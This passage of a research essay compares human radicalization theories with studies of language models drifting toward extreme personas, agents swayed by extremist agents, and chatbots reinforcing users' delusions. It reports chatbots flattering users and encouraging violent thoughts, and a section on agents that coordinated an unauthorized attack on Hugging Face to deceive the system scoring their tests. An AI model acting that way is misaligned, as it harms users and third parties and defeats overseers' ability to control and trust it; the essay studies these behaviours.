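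Seckin and colleagues got different results when they reworded the question about war, apparently because the new wording made the model drop the persona and explain that it was an AI. Such answers were rare early in the conversation and reached 6% to 8% by the end of the resonance condition. Seckin and colleagues suggest that the beliefs had become extreme enough to trigger the model's safety training. The persona may also have been fading, as assigned personas do in long conversations. Removing these answers left the main pattern intact.

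Some personas also confused supporters of a belief with its opponents. In about 2.5% of conversations, they gave colder ratings to the people who agreed with them. For example, one persona disliked heavy social media use but rated the "supporters" of its belief low because it mistook them for supporters of social media.

Other checks were more reassuring. Personas gave fairly consistent answers when Seckin and colleagues asked each question nine times before the conversation. They also mention replications in two other open models, but their appendix gives results for only one, Qwen3-8B, which showed the same general pattern. They say that the experiment is about the vulnerability of AI agents and that such agents aren't models of humans. Each conversation involved only two agents, so no persona was exposed to a third agent's views.

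### A few extremists in a larger group

In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed 104 agents in a network where each had about six neighbors. Five were extremists, with instructions that specified their answers and forbade them to change their views. The other 99 had ordinary personas. For up to five rounds, each ordinary agent read the messages it received, rated six statements from 1 to 7 and wrote a diary entry that it could read in the next round.

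In an election scenario, the extremists supported an outsider candidate and spread claims of electoral fraud. Chen and colleagues surveyed the agents before they interacted, then measured drift as how far, on average, the agents' answers had moved toward the extremists' answers.

| Model | Drift after round 1 | Final drift, all agents | Final drift, ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.85 | 2.78 | 2.72 |
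| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.84 | 2.89 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.89 | 2.86 | 2.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.53 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The average for all agents includes the extremists, who could not move. Replacing five ordinary people with five extremists raises a group's average even if nobody influences anyone:

D(all) = (1 − ρ) × D(ordinary) + ρ × G

Here *ρ* is the extremists' share of the group, 5/104, and *G* is the distance from the average starting answer to the extremists' answer. The last term adds about 0.2 points for each model. That is a small part of the drift in GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Qwen, but more than a fifth of it in Claude.

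Claude's agents moved almost as far as the others in the first round, but they reversed more than half of that shift in the second round and kept moving back slowly after that, so their final shift was small. They did not refuse to answer or add disclaimers. The diary may have helped them reconsider, or Claude's training may favor moderate answers once the first heated messages are no longer new. Chen and colleagues don't test either explanation. People can also get carried away and reconsider later, but a militant group usually works hard to keep its members from reconsidering.

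#### Whether the extremists caused the drift

Chen and colleagues didn't run the opinion scenarios for five rounds without extremists, so some of the drift could come from answering the same questions repeatedly or from reading any news about an election. However, the agents became more hostile to the political establishment but less willing to support electoral reform, which the extremists considered a trap. This suggests that the extremists' messages mattered, since general excitement about politics would probably have increased both hostility and support for reform.

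The number of extremists made almost no difference. In a financial-crisis scenario with DeepSeek, the ordinary agents drifted by 2.79 points with one extremist, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten. This is hard to reconcile with social comparison, because learning that ten neighbors in a hundred are emptying their bank accounts gives a person a different picture of his group than learning that one is.

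The way messages spread may explain it. Under the default rule, an agent that had received the extremists' story kept passing it on, so one source could eventually reach nearly everyone, and a second would then add little. A story in an agent's context seems to have influenced that agent largely regardless of how many others believed it, though the two smaller groups of extremists were still causing slow changes when the runs ended.

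A separate experiment did include runs without extremists. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The extremists always betrayed. GPT-5.5 agents cooperated 95.4% of the time without extremists and 83.0% of the time with them.

Part of that fall is self-defense. With six neighbors each, five extremists take part in roughly 30 of the network's 312 games per round. If every player in those games always betrayed, and everyone else behaved as before, cooperation would be

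0.954 × (1 − 30/312) ≈ 0.86

The observed rate was slightly lower, so ordinary agents apparently also became more suspicious of each other. This is some evidence of contagion, since they exchanged no messages in this game. However, it is evidence of distrust, and a cautious player can be distrustful without holding an extreme belief.

### Models without a fixed extremist

The closest test of group polarization in language models comes from the debates in Ko and Geiping. Pairs of models, either two copies of the same model or two different ones, discussed 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. Usually one model had instructions to support a proposal and the other to oppose it, but in one variant both simply discussed it.

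Ko and Geiping used embeddings of the messages to compare where conversations ended. Conversations between copies of the same model tended to end in a region characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, after the states that a physical system tends to settle into. The regions also appeared when neither copy had a side to defend, so the debate format didn't produce them.

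When different models talked, they usually moved toward each other. Ko and Geiping measured this as

C = 1 − d(mixed) / d(self)

Here *d*(self) is the distance between the models' final messages when each talked to its own copy, and *d*(mixed) is the distance when they talked to each other. *C* is 1 if talking to each other reduced the distance to zero and 0 if it left the distance unchanged. *C* averaged 0.24 over 17 pairs, ranging from 0.68 for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

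The models often influenced each other unequally. On average, Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way toward its partner's usual endpoint, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way. Claude Haiku tends to comment on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do this more. Flattery also spread, most strongly from Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5. The models also moved in directions that neither partner's habits explained, so they were not only converging.

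When copies of the same model discussed a topic without assigned sides, they settled at a level of support particular to that model and did not keep moving toward an extreme. In debates between different models, several moved toward neutrality whether they were assigned to support or oppose the proposal. Grok kept a strong position, and some GPT models told to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it.

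Two copies of one model didn't reliably polarize in conversation, even though they are about as like-minded as two speakers can be. The argument-based explanation of human polarization predicts this, because the copies have the same parameters and neither can offer an argument the other couldn't have produced. The comparison-based explanation fits less well, because copies that tried to outdo each other would have moved to slightly more extreme positions at each turn. Developers also train many models to be even-handed on controversial topics, which may have suppressed a tendency to polarize.

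Copies can still escalate when the subject is less political. Ko and Geiping recount a report by Anthropic that more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm. If every reply were 10% more enthusiastic than the one before, 20 replies would multiply the original enthusiasm by

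1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7

A very small bias can therefore have a large effect, though a conversation can settle only if the growth eventually slows. This feedback doesn't require new arguments or comparison with a group, and two people who keep congratulating each other can produce it too.

### Chatbots and users who escalate together

Mutual reinforcement has done the most visible harm when one partner was a person. Over months of conversation, some users have come to believe that their chatbot is conscious or that they have made a historic discovery. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analyzed 390,447 messages from 19 people with such experiences. Many came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them.

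Another language model labeled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, which here meant a sincere belief in something impossible or highly implausible. It applied this label to 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'. Mehta and colleagues then estimated how delusional messages affected later ones. For each speaker, their model is roughly

log-odds(delusional message) = α + β(self) z(self) + β(other) z(other)

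Each *z* rises when the relevant speaker endorses a delusion, then decays with each turn. *β* is the strength of the influence and *α* is a baseline. Influence can accumulate because new messages can arrive before the effect of earlier ones has faded.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
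| User on the same user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded almost immediately. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest message largely determines how far a model is from its default persona. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. Averaged over the logs, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. It raised the odds of another delusional message from the chatbot about threefold.

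The chatbots were about as consistent with themselves as the users were, since self-influence had a similar strength and half-life in both. Most of the gap in average influence arose because the chatbots endorsed delusions nearly twice as often as the users did, so they had more such messages to be consistent with.

This pattern fits the context-continuation account very well, because a text in which an assistant has repeatedly called the user a prophet will probably continue that way. People also try to stay consistent with what they have said, often because backing down is embarrassing, but the chatbot's behavior can be explained without anything like embarrassment.

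The estimates describe how messages followed one another and can't establish what caused them. If a conversation stays on the user's divine mission, both sides will keep producing delusional messages even if their earlier messages have no further effect. The model that labeled the messages read each one together with the three before it, which may also have exaggerated the continuity. Still, a statistical model that left out the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the data much worse, which supports mutual influence over the view that chatbots merely echo delusions users bring to them. All 19 users had reported harm, so their logs can't be used to estimate how often long conversations end this way.

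#### Approval in the logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) found signs of sycophancy, meaning flattery and uncritical agreement, in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. One user believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to be killed. The user later died by suicide during a conversation with the chatbot.

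That case contains several elements of the 3N model, including a narrative that justifies killing and a companion that the user loved and trusted. But it describes how a person was radicalized. Although the chatbot served some of the functions of a network for the user, it doesn't follow that the user did the same for the chatbot.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) formally models a perfectly rational user talking to a sycophantic chatbot. The user can spiral into a false belief even if the chatbot doesn't flatter them and states only facts, as long as it selects facts that support what they already think. For example, suppose five facts each double the odds of a belief and five others each halve them. Learning all ten would leave the odds unchanged, but a user who heard only the five favorable facts, and took them for a fair sample, would multiply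 the odds by 2⁵, or 32.

A chatbot can give users one-sided arguments, much as a like-minded group does for its members. The group's members usually share the bias, but a chatbot can supply such arguments to anyone, including two users with opposite beliefs.

*DelusionEval* (2026) tested how current models would continue 677 conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, and the models still showed behaviors associated with such spirals. Researchers could use the same method to test the estimates by Mehta and colleagues experimentally without exposing anyone to harm. They could replace the chatbot's earlier endorsements of the delusion with neutral answers, keep the user's messages, and measure how much less often the next answer endorses the delusion.

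### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on cybersecurity problems. Hundreds of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The nonprofit METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board.

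The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, a Greek news report, the agents that communicated had mistakenly received an impossible task. One left a message asking for help, and others found it. 688 agents took part in the attack. Many wrote that it was outside the scope of their test, but with few exceptions they took part anyway. One agent began to coordinate the others although nobody had given it that role. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the agents pursued goals they could not have achieved individually.

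Neither Newsbeast nor Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) mentions any grievance or ideology among the agents. They wanted to pass their tests, and attacking Hugging Face was part of learning how to deceive the system that scored them. If that is right, hundreds of agents joined in serious misconduct with little more than a network, and without the need or narrative that the 3N model also requires. The impossible task may still have mattered, since failing at such tasks strengthened Claude's representation of desperation, but none of these accounts reports measuring this in OpenAI's agents.

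Some of the messages resemble deference to a group. Mother Jones quotes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective". It first tried to delay, then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail individually. Other agents wrote that they were sacrificing for the swarm, which could be compared to identity fusion.

But the number of participants makes the evidence for social influence look stronger than it is. The agents ran on only a few models, and copies of the same model facing the same kind of problem will often make the same choice. Seven hundred copies may therefore have repeated one weakness, whereas seven hundred people who join a crime have each overcome their own upbringing and doubts. The message board certainly spread useful information, but it's less clear whether it changed what the agents were willing to do.

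An experimenter could separate these effects by giving new agents edited versions of the board. One version would omit every appeal to the group, another would omit the technical information, and a third would include a few agents who refused and explained why, as in Asch's experiment. If one refusal sharply reduced participation, the agents' behavior would notably resemble human conformity, though a program continuing the text would also be more likely to refuse after reading a refusal.

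The investigators had little time and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the records. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught any.

### Agreeableness or the wish for approval

A person in a radical group may say extreme things because the others approve, and may come to believe those things. People care more about approval from friends than from strangers, and often say one thing in front of the group and another in private. A language model might adopt its conversation partner's position for a simpler reason. Post-training rewards answers that people like, and people like agreement, so training can leave a model with a general habit of agreeing.

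In the experiment by Seckin and colleagues, the influencer never saw the personas' questionnaire answers, so an extreme answer could not win its approval. A person who was only trying to please the influencer could have answered more moderately, but the personas' answers remained extreme. Either the pressure had changed the positions they would take with anyone, or the model didn't distinguish between audiences. The second seems more likely for a small model with thirty turns of heated conversation in its context. Researchers could test it by telling the persona before each question whether the influencer would read the answer.

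In that experiment, tactics based on approval also weren't consistently more effective than the others. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, one extremist had about as much effect as ten, but if the effect came from a wish for approval, ten should have had more. These results count against the wish for approval as an explanation, though neither experiment aimed to measure it.

Agreeableness doesn't explain everything. A model that simply agreed with its partner should have adopted the trivial beliefs about as readily as the important ones. That didn't happen, although the difference between the topics complicates the comparison. In the chat logs, the chatbots' consistency with their own messages had more influence over time than their agreement with the user, so agreeableness may start a spiral that the model's own text then sustains.

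The differences between models suggest that training matters. Claude Haiku resisted its partners while GPT-4.1 nano followed them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed most of its drift while three other models kept theirs. But these models differ in size and many other ways, not only in how strongly their developers rewarded agreement.

A direct test would be to run the same conversations with a model before and after post-training. If learned agreeableness causes the drift, it should be much weaker before post-training, whereas it should already be present if the model is continuing its context. Researchers could also suppress the sycophancy direction in the trained model's activations while its conversation partner pushes a belief. To find a counterpart of the wish for approval, they would have to look for a different signal that rises with praise, falls with rejection and leads the model to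 take whatever position its current audience rewards, including a moderate one.

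## Stages and growing commitment

Damaged self-worth, a narrative about who is to blame, and a group of angry friends could push someone toward violence in any order, or all at once. In Moghaddam's more specific staircase model, people reach each stage only from the one before it. A language model that becomes slightly more extreme with every turn can appear to move through the same stages, but simpler processes could produce the same transcript.

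### The staircase, floor by floor

When Moghaddam published the model in 2005, he described what people on each floor think and feel, and which of them go further.

| Floor | What happens there | Who goes up |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | People judge whether society treats them fairly | Those who feel wronged and want to change things |
| First | They look for ways to get ahead or be heard | Those who find none |
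| Second | They blame an enemy for their situation | Those who are ready to attack it physically |
| Third | A secret group persuades them that terrorism is moral | Those who commit themselves to the group |
| Fourth | In a small cell, they learn to divide the world into "us" and "them" | Those whom the group prepares for an attack |
| Fifth | They overcome their reluctance to kill and carry out the attack | |

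For example, an unemployed engineer may see less qualified men with better connections get the jobs he applied for. If a labor court hears his complaint, he should go no further than the first floor, perhaps even if he loses, because people tolerate a bad outcome better when they have had a say in a fair process. If nobody listens, he may start to blame a foreign power that supports his government. Recruiters can then offer him a secret life with its own morality. Once he belongs to a cell of four or five people, he has little chance of leaving. On the top floor, he classes civilians as part of the enemy. Because they don't see the attack coming, they can't plead with him or give the other signals that would normally stop one person from killing another.

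Under the model, therefore, a person must meet each condition before moving to the next floor. This is a stronger claim than that terrorists tend to be aggrieved, angry and isolated. For example, an engineer who got a fair hearing shouldn't reach the third floor, however many recruiters he meets.

### Evidence on the order of events

Ragnhild Lygre, then a psychology student in Norway, at first considered the staircase a promising way to organize what psychologists know about terrorism, but she became more doubtful when she reviewed the evidence. In *Terrorisme* (Lygre, 2009), she found that research supported most of the theories Moghaddam had placed on the floors, but not the transitions between floors, and that little evidence linked the theories directly to terrorism. She concluded that a staircase might be the wrong metaphor, and returned to the question with three colleagues in a journal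 article, *Terrorism as a process* (2011).

This gap in the evidence doesn't prove that the transitions are wrong. A psychologist can run an experiment on conformity in an afternoon, but to test a transition, researchers would have to follow thousands of aggrieved people for years, and hardly any of them would join a terrorist group. *Conspiratorial misogyny and the radicalization continuum* still presents the staircase as an account of when radical beliefs lead to violence. Moghaddam later co-wrote *Terrorism, radicalization and de-radicalization* (Doosje et al., 2016), which presents a simpler model with three phases, in which a person becomes sensitive to radical ideas, joins a group and then acts.

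Studying the transitions between stages requires knowing when they happened. In *Toward a Behavioral Model of “Homegrown” Radicalization Trajectories*, Klausen, Campion and colleagues (2016) reconstructed the lives of 68 Americans convicted of terrorism offenses inspired by al-Qaeda. They adapted a New York Police Department model that broadly resembles the staircase. In this model, a person first searches for answers, then detaches from his old life, immerses himself in a group of extremists and finally prepares for violence. The researchers assigned 24 behaviors to these stages. They used court records, news reports and the offenders' own posts to determine when each behavior first appeared, and checked whether the timing matched the model.

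Personal crises and signs of disillusionment came in the early period in more than 90% of cases. Changes in lifestyle and attempts to convert others came at the expected time in more than 80%. Immersion in a group came at the expected time in only about 60% of cases, and earlier in the rest. Dropping out of school, which many people consider a warning sign, was a poor indicator. Most of the offenders hadn't dropped out, and most of those who had did so in the two years after they radicalized. Threats and online support for terrorism could appear at any point.

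The median time from first exploring extremist ideas to the offense was a little over four years, but individual cases varied widely. Mohamed Mohamud, a student in Oregon, wanted to fight abroad until he learned he was on the no-fly list. He then planned to bomb a Christmas tree lighting in Portland. Being barred from flying led him to a different kind of violence instead of stopping him, which fits a model where several routes lead to the same goal better than a model of radicalization as a single staircase.

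Part of the order that Klausen and colleagues found follows from their method. People have to buy the materials for a bomb before they can use it, and each timeline ended with the crime or the arrest, so preparation came late. The coders also recorded only the first date of each behavior, so a man who left the movement for a year and then returned would appear to have progressed steadily.

The larger problem is that everyone in the sample had committed an offense. Testing a gate also requires people who stopped, to see whether they lacked the condition for going further. Klausen and colleagues defend studying only offenders with a rough estimate of 300 homegrown terrorists among 3 million American Muslims, or one in 10,000, a rate that makes it hopeless to predict terrorism from such broad traits. This is a good argument against profiling a religion, but the comparison group could consist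 of people who had sought out extremist preachers or quarreled with their mosque and then went no further.

Later studies covered more offenders but still had no comparison group of people who hadn't offended. *Radicalization Trajectories* (2020) identified sequences of behavior that usually came before terrorist crimes, including common pairs in which one behavior followed another. These pairs are useful for assessing risk, but they are a much weaker pattern than a full staircase. *Research Rooted in Machine Learning Challenges Conventional Thinking About the Pathways* (2023), an article from NIJ, the US Justice Department's research agency, describes a study of 1,241 American and British jihadists. It reports that the findings validated the idea of a linear path from extremist ideas to extremist action. All of these people had committed terrorist offenses, so the study can't establish that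 any step on the path was necessary.

Other research gives reasons to doubt a single path. Michael Jensen and colleagues compared the life histories of violent and nonviolent American extremists and found several combinations of causes that led to violence, though their method didn't look for the order in which those causes occurred. *Beyond binary* warns that people can skip steps, move backward or hold several roles at once. In interviews for *The process towards violent extremism*, some people described leaving their ideology because of doubts, legal risks or the sacrifices it required, then returning because they considered it part of who they really were. A staircase model could include a way down, but it doesn't explain why someone would stay attached to an ideology after leaving it.

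Stages can also come from the way researchers sort their material. Doan, Russo and colleagues analyzed 12,747 posts by people whose relatives or friends believed in QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a satanic elite (*Beyond the Rabbit Hole*, 2026). They sorted 198 topics by hand into conditions before radicalization, triggers, and characteristics afterwards. Their diagram connects topics from left to right, but a connection means only that two topics appeared in the same person's story. If a mother had quarreled with her family before she discovered QAnon, the quarrel could still have been counted as a characteristic that followed radicalization. Researchers who label a chatbot's answers as "grievance", "blame" and "violence" could likewise mistake the order of their categories for the order of events.

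### Three processes behind one transcript

Suppose a persona complains about an insult, then blames an enemy, then calls violence justified and finally agrees to take part in it. One explanation is that each stage depends on the one before. A call to violence affects the persona only if it already accepts the justification, and the justification works only if it already blames the enemy. Another explanation is that every message adds a little evidence about how the persona should behave, and its behavior shifts once the total passes a threshold. A third possibility is that only the latest message matters, and the persona escalates because the user does.

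These processes respond differently when an experimenter changes the conversation.

| Change to the conversation | Gates | Accumulating evidence | Latest message only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one earlier step | The persona stops below the gap | The persona moves somewhat less far | No effect |
| Shuffle the earlier steps | Most orders fail | No effect | No effect |
| Try to reverse the change | Repairing the original grievance does little once the persona has passed that gate | Enough contrary evidence brings the persona back | One ordinary message is enough |

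For example, an experimenter could keep the call to violence last and shuffle the messages about the insult, the enemy and the justification. If each stage strictly requires the one before it, only one of the six possible orders leads to the final stage. If evidence accumulates, all six orders give the same result, but deleting a message changes it. If only the latest message matters, deleting all the earlier ones wouldn't change the result.

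Accumulating evidence also produces the gradual narrowing that Moghaddam wanted to explain, so the narrowing doesn't settle whether there are gates. People start with different degrees of resistance and encounter different amounts of propaganda, so many will move a little and very few will pass the tipping point, even without gates.

Accumulation and dependence on the latest message are the two ends of a scale:

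L = b + e(n) + w·e(n − 1) + w²·e(n − 2) + …

Here *L* is the persona's tendency to give an extreme answer, *b* is its starting tendency, *e*(*n*) is the push from the latest message, and *w* is the share of a push that survives each further turn. Pushes accumulate in full if *w* is 1, and only the latest one counts if *w* is 0.

The half-lives that Mehta and colleagues estimated from delusional chat logs translate into values of *w*. For the user's influence on the chatbot, a half-life of 0.46 turns gives

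w = 0.5^(1/0.46) ≈ 0.22

The chatbot's influence on itself had a half-life of 2.52 turns, so about 76% of it remained after one turn, by which point most of the user's influence on the chatbot was gone. A single conversation can therefore contain both processes.

There is less evidence that a model must pass through one stage before reaching the next. Lu and colleagues found in a regression that the latest message largely determined how far a model was from its default persona. Ding and colleagues found that a working session changed a model's manner about as much when shuffled as in its original order. Neither experiment involved a political cause, though, and a model might accept violence only after a particular sequence of steps even if it can become informal without one.

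### When steady evidence looks like a sudden step

Models change abruptly in some experiments. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) explains this by treating a model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, that the text calls for a certain persona and that it doesn't. The abruptness might also suggest that the model has passed a gate between stages, but the paper's explanation is simpler.

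In the main experiments, the context consisted of up to 128 short exchanges. Each contained a question about whether the assistant would make a certain statement, such as that it would do whatever it takes to get what it wants, and a yes or no answer that fitted the target persona. The target was a psychopath, a narcissist, a Machiavellian, a moral nihilist or someone who believes life has no meaning. The model then answered a new question of the same kind, and the researchers measured the probability it gave to the answer that fitted the persona. They also steered the model along a direction that separated answers that fitted the persona from answers that didn't.

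By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a hypothesis are its log-odds before any evidence plus the weight of the evidence. If every example weighed the same, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, *N*. Earlier research had found that additional examples matter less and less, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply *N* by a discount, *N*^(−*α*). Steering adds a fixed amount whatever the text contains. The result is

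log-odds(persona) = a·m + b + γN^(1 − α)

Here *m* is the strength of the steering and *a* is the effect of one unit of it. The starting log-odds are *b*, which is strongly negative for a persona as far from the default as a psychopath. *γ* is the weight of the evidence, and a larger *α* makes additional examples lose their value faster. The probability of the persona is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

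Suppose there is no steering, and let *b* be −6, *γ* be 1.2 and *α* be 0.4. These values are invented, but they produce a typical curve:

| Examples (N) | Log-odds | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −3.2 | 4% |
| 8 | −1.8 | 14% |
| 15 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 30 | 3.2 | 96% |

The examples in this model are all of the same kind, and later ones add less to the log-odds. Even so, someone who tested it after eight examples and again after 30 would probably conclude that something important had happened in between. The first example adds 1.2 to the log-odds but raises the probability by only about 0.6 percentage points. The fifteenth adds about 0.25 and raises it by 6 points, because a small change in log-odds changes the probability much more when the two hypotheses are almost equally likely.

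The same equation gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1 / (1 − α))

With the invented values, *N*\* is about 14.6. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, *N*\* falls to about 7.4. A change in the activations can thus replace about half of the text, and a model that has already moved toward a persona for some other reason needs much less text to adopt it.

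If the persona is less foreign to the model, so that *b* is −1 instead of −6, the probability rises sooner, reaching 85% after four examples and 96% after eight. This could explain why most of the scores in the experiment by Seckin and colleagues rose quickly and then levelled off. Accumulation can therefore look like a sudden step or an early plateau, depending on the value of *b*.

#### How well the formula fits

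Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to part of their data and predicted the model's behavior at steering strengths they had left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predictions and results averaged 0.98 over the five personas. It was similar for two other small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which often adopted the persona after only a few examples. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

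They also tried a task without personas, in which the examples taught the model to mislabel the sentiment of financial news. The correlation was 0.96, so the process apparently isn't specific to character.

Many smooth, S-shaped curves would correlate highly with such data. The prediction of *N*\* is more impressive, because it depends on locating the change. The correlation for *N*\* was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. The equation failed when very strong steering made the models answer at random. Steering had no clear effect on another small model, Phi-4-mini.

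These results are strong evidence that, at least in this setting, a model's answers don't depend only on the latest message. The final question always had the same form, yet a model's answers could change from almost never fitting the persona to almost always fitting it as the number of earlier examples grew. The two sets of findings are compatible because the latest message varies a great deal in ordinary conversations, so it may explain most of the differences between answers there even if the earlier text also has an effect.

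The results may not rule out gates. The equation includes only the number of examples, so it can't represent their order. For each number, the researchers drew 100 random sequences and fitted the equation to the averages. If the model switched abruptly in every sequence, but after a different number of examples each time, the averages would still form a smooth curve. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that the equation fits averages better than individual results. They could distinguish abrupt switches from gradual change by adding one example at a time to a single sequence and plotting the probability after each.

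Even if every sequence showed a gradual curve, that would be weak evidence against a staircase model, because the task has no natural stages. Agreeing with one callous statement isn't a step toward agreeing with another in the way that blaming an enemy might be a step toward attacking him.

Reversal remains untested as well, because all the examples supported the target. The derivation allows for examples that contradict it:

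log-odds(persona) = b + γ(F − A)N^(−α)

*F* is the number of examples for the persona, *A* is the number against it, and *N* is their sum. In the invented case, 30 examples for the persona produced a probability of 96%. Nine examples against it would reduce this to about 45%, and 30 would bring it back to 0.2%. If one example against it were enough to do that in practice, the latest message would matter more than the equation allows. If 30 were not enough, the model would have some form of commitment that the evidence in the text doesn't explain.

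The equation also fits the context-continuation account. Without steering, it predicts the model's answers from the number of examples in the text, and a second model could presumably predict them from the same text. The steering results also show that an identifiable state inside the model can have the same effect as the text, but they don't show that this state contains anything a reader couldn't have inferred from the transcript.

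### Commitment through one's own acts

The messages in a conversation come from both sides, and people may be influenced more by what they have done themselves than by what they have heard. Shelton Bell, one of the offenders studied by Klausen and colleagues, filmed himself and a companion destroying two statues of Jesus in a Florida cemetery. Less than three months later, he had cheated a business partner to pay for his travel and left for the Middle East to join al-Qaeda. The vandalism may only have expressed a conviction he already had, but it may also have strengthened it, since it is harder to admit that a cause is wrong after committing such an act for it.

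The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their conduct. They can't undo what they have done, so they often change what they believe. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a dull task and then tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Some students received $1 for this and others $20. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20. Festinger's explanation was that $20 was a sufficient reason to lie, while the students who received only $1 reduced their discomfort by deciding that they hadn't really lied.

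Daryl Bem thought the result could be explained without discomfort. In his view, people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do, just as they work out other people's. A man who praises a task for $20 probably wants the money, while a man who praises it for $1 may well like it. In 1967 Bem described the experiment to observers and asked them to estimate how a participant had felt about the task. Their estimates showed the same pattern as the participants' own ratings.

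Bem had in effect shown that a text description of the situation was enough to predict the result, so the result alone was not evidence of discomfort. In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper looked for better evidence by giving students a placebo pill before having them write an essay against their own views. Students who expected the pill to make them tense changed their attitudes much less than the others, presumably because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. This is hard to explain if people infer their attitudes only from their own conduct, since the pill doesn't change what the essay implies about its author.

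#### GPT-4o and the essay about Putin

In 2025, Steven Lehr and colleagues tried a similar experiment on the language model GPT-4o. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then evaluate him. Its evaluations shifted in the direction of the essay, and shifted much more when the prompt had given it an apparent choice of which essay to write. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-4o has a functional analog of a human self, though they left open how the effect arises.

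The essay was still in the context, though, and a page of praise for Putin makes a favorable rating likely, whoever wrote it. Its presence alone can't explain the effect of choice, because it was there in both conditions, but Bem's reasoning can. An author who chose to praise Putin probably likes him more than one who had to, so a reader would expect the first author to rate him higher. The same kind of inference may explain why models trained on insecure code showed less malice when the code was written at a teacher's request than when it was written without a reason.

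Evidence from people makes the effect of choice on GPT-4o look even less like a sign of a self. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication of the essay experiment in 39 laboratories, with nearly 4,900 participants. Writing against their own views changed people's attitudes more than writing on a neutral subject did. Yet people who felt free to refuse didn't change significantly more than those who felt they had to write. GPT-4o therefore matched the textbook result more closely than people did, as one would expect from a program that had learned about dissonance from texts describing it. The comparison is imperfect, because the essays dealt with different subjects and the instructions about choice may have worked better on the model.

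In their experiments, Bigelow and colleagues wrote the earlier answers themselves and placed them in the assistant's turns. The model took on the persona even though it had never chosen any of those answers and so had nothing to justify. Similarly, in experiments on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues secretly altered people's survey answers, and many participants then defended opinions they hadn't given. Accepting a false record therefore doesn't clearly distinguish models from people.

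People and language models differ more clearly in what happens when the record of an act is lost. Matthew Lieberman and colleagues reported in 2001 that patients with amnesia came to prefer the art prints they had chosen over those they had rejected, as much as healthy people did, even though they couldn't remember choosing. Critics have since shown that random errors in the first ranking can produce an apparent change in preference in this type of experiment, so the finding is less secure than it once seemed. If it holds, an act can have a lasting effect on a person who doesn't remember it. In a language model with fixed parameters, deleting every trace of the essay from the context must remove its effect.

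A dissonance-like process could still operate while the essay is in the model's context. To test for this, researchers could first show the model the same essay labeled as its own work, the user's or a newspaper column. If the model's rating of Putin moved equally in each case, authorship would not matter, so there would be no commitment to explain. If only its own essay had an effect, researchers could then have a second model predict the rating from each transcript, as Bem's observers did.

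The equivalent of the pill for a language model would be an intervention on its activations. Researchers would first need to find a signal that rises when the model writes something contrary to its earlier position and falls once its stated attitude has changed. They could then suppress that signal without altering the text. If the attitude stopped changing, the signal would be a plausible mechanistic counterpart of dissonance. None of the experiments described here has found such a signal.

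### Changing the past and keeping the last message

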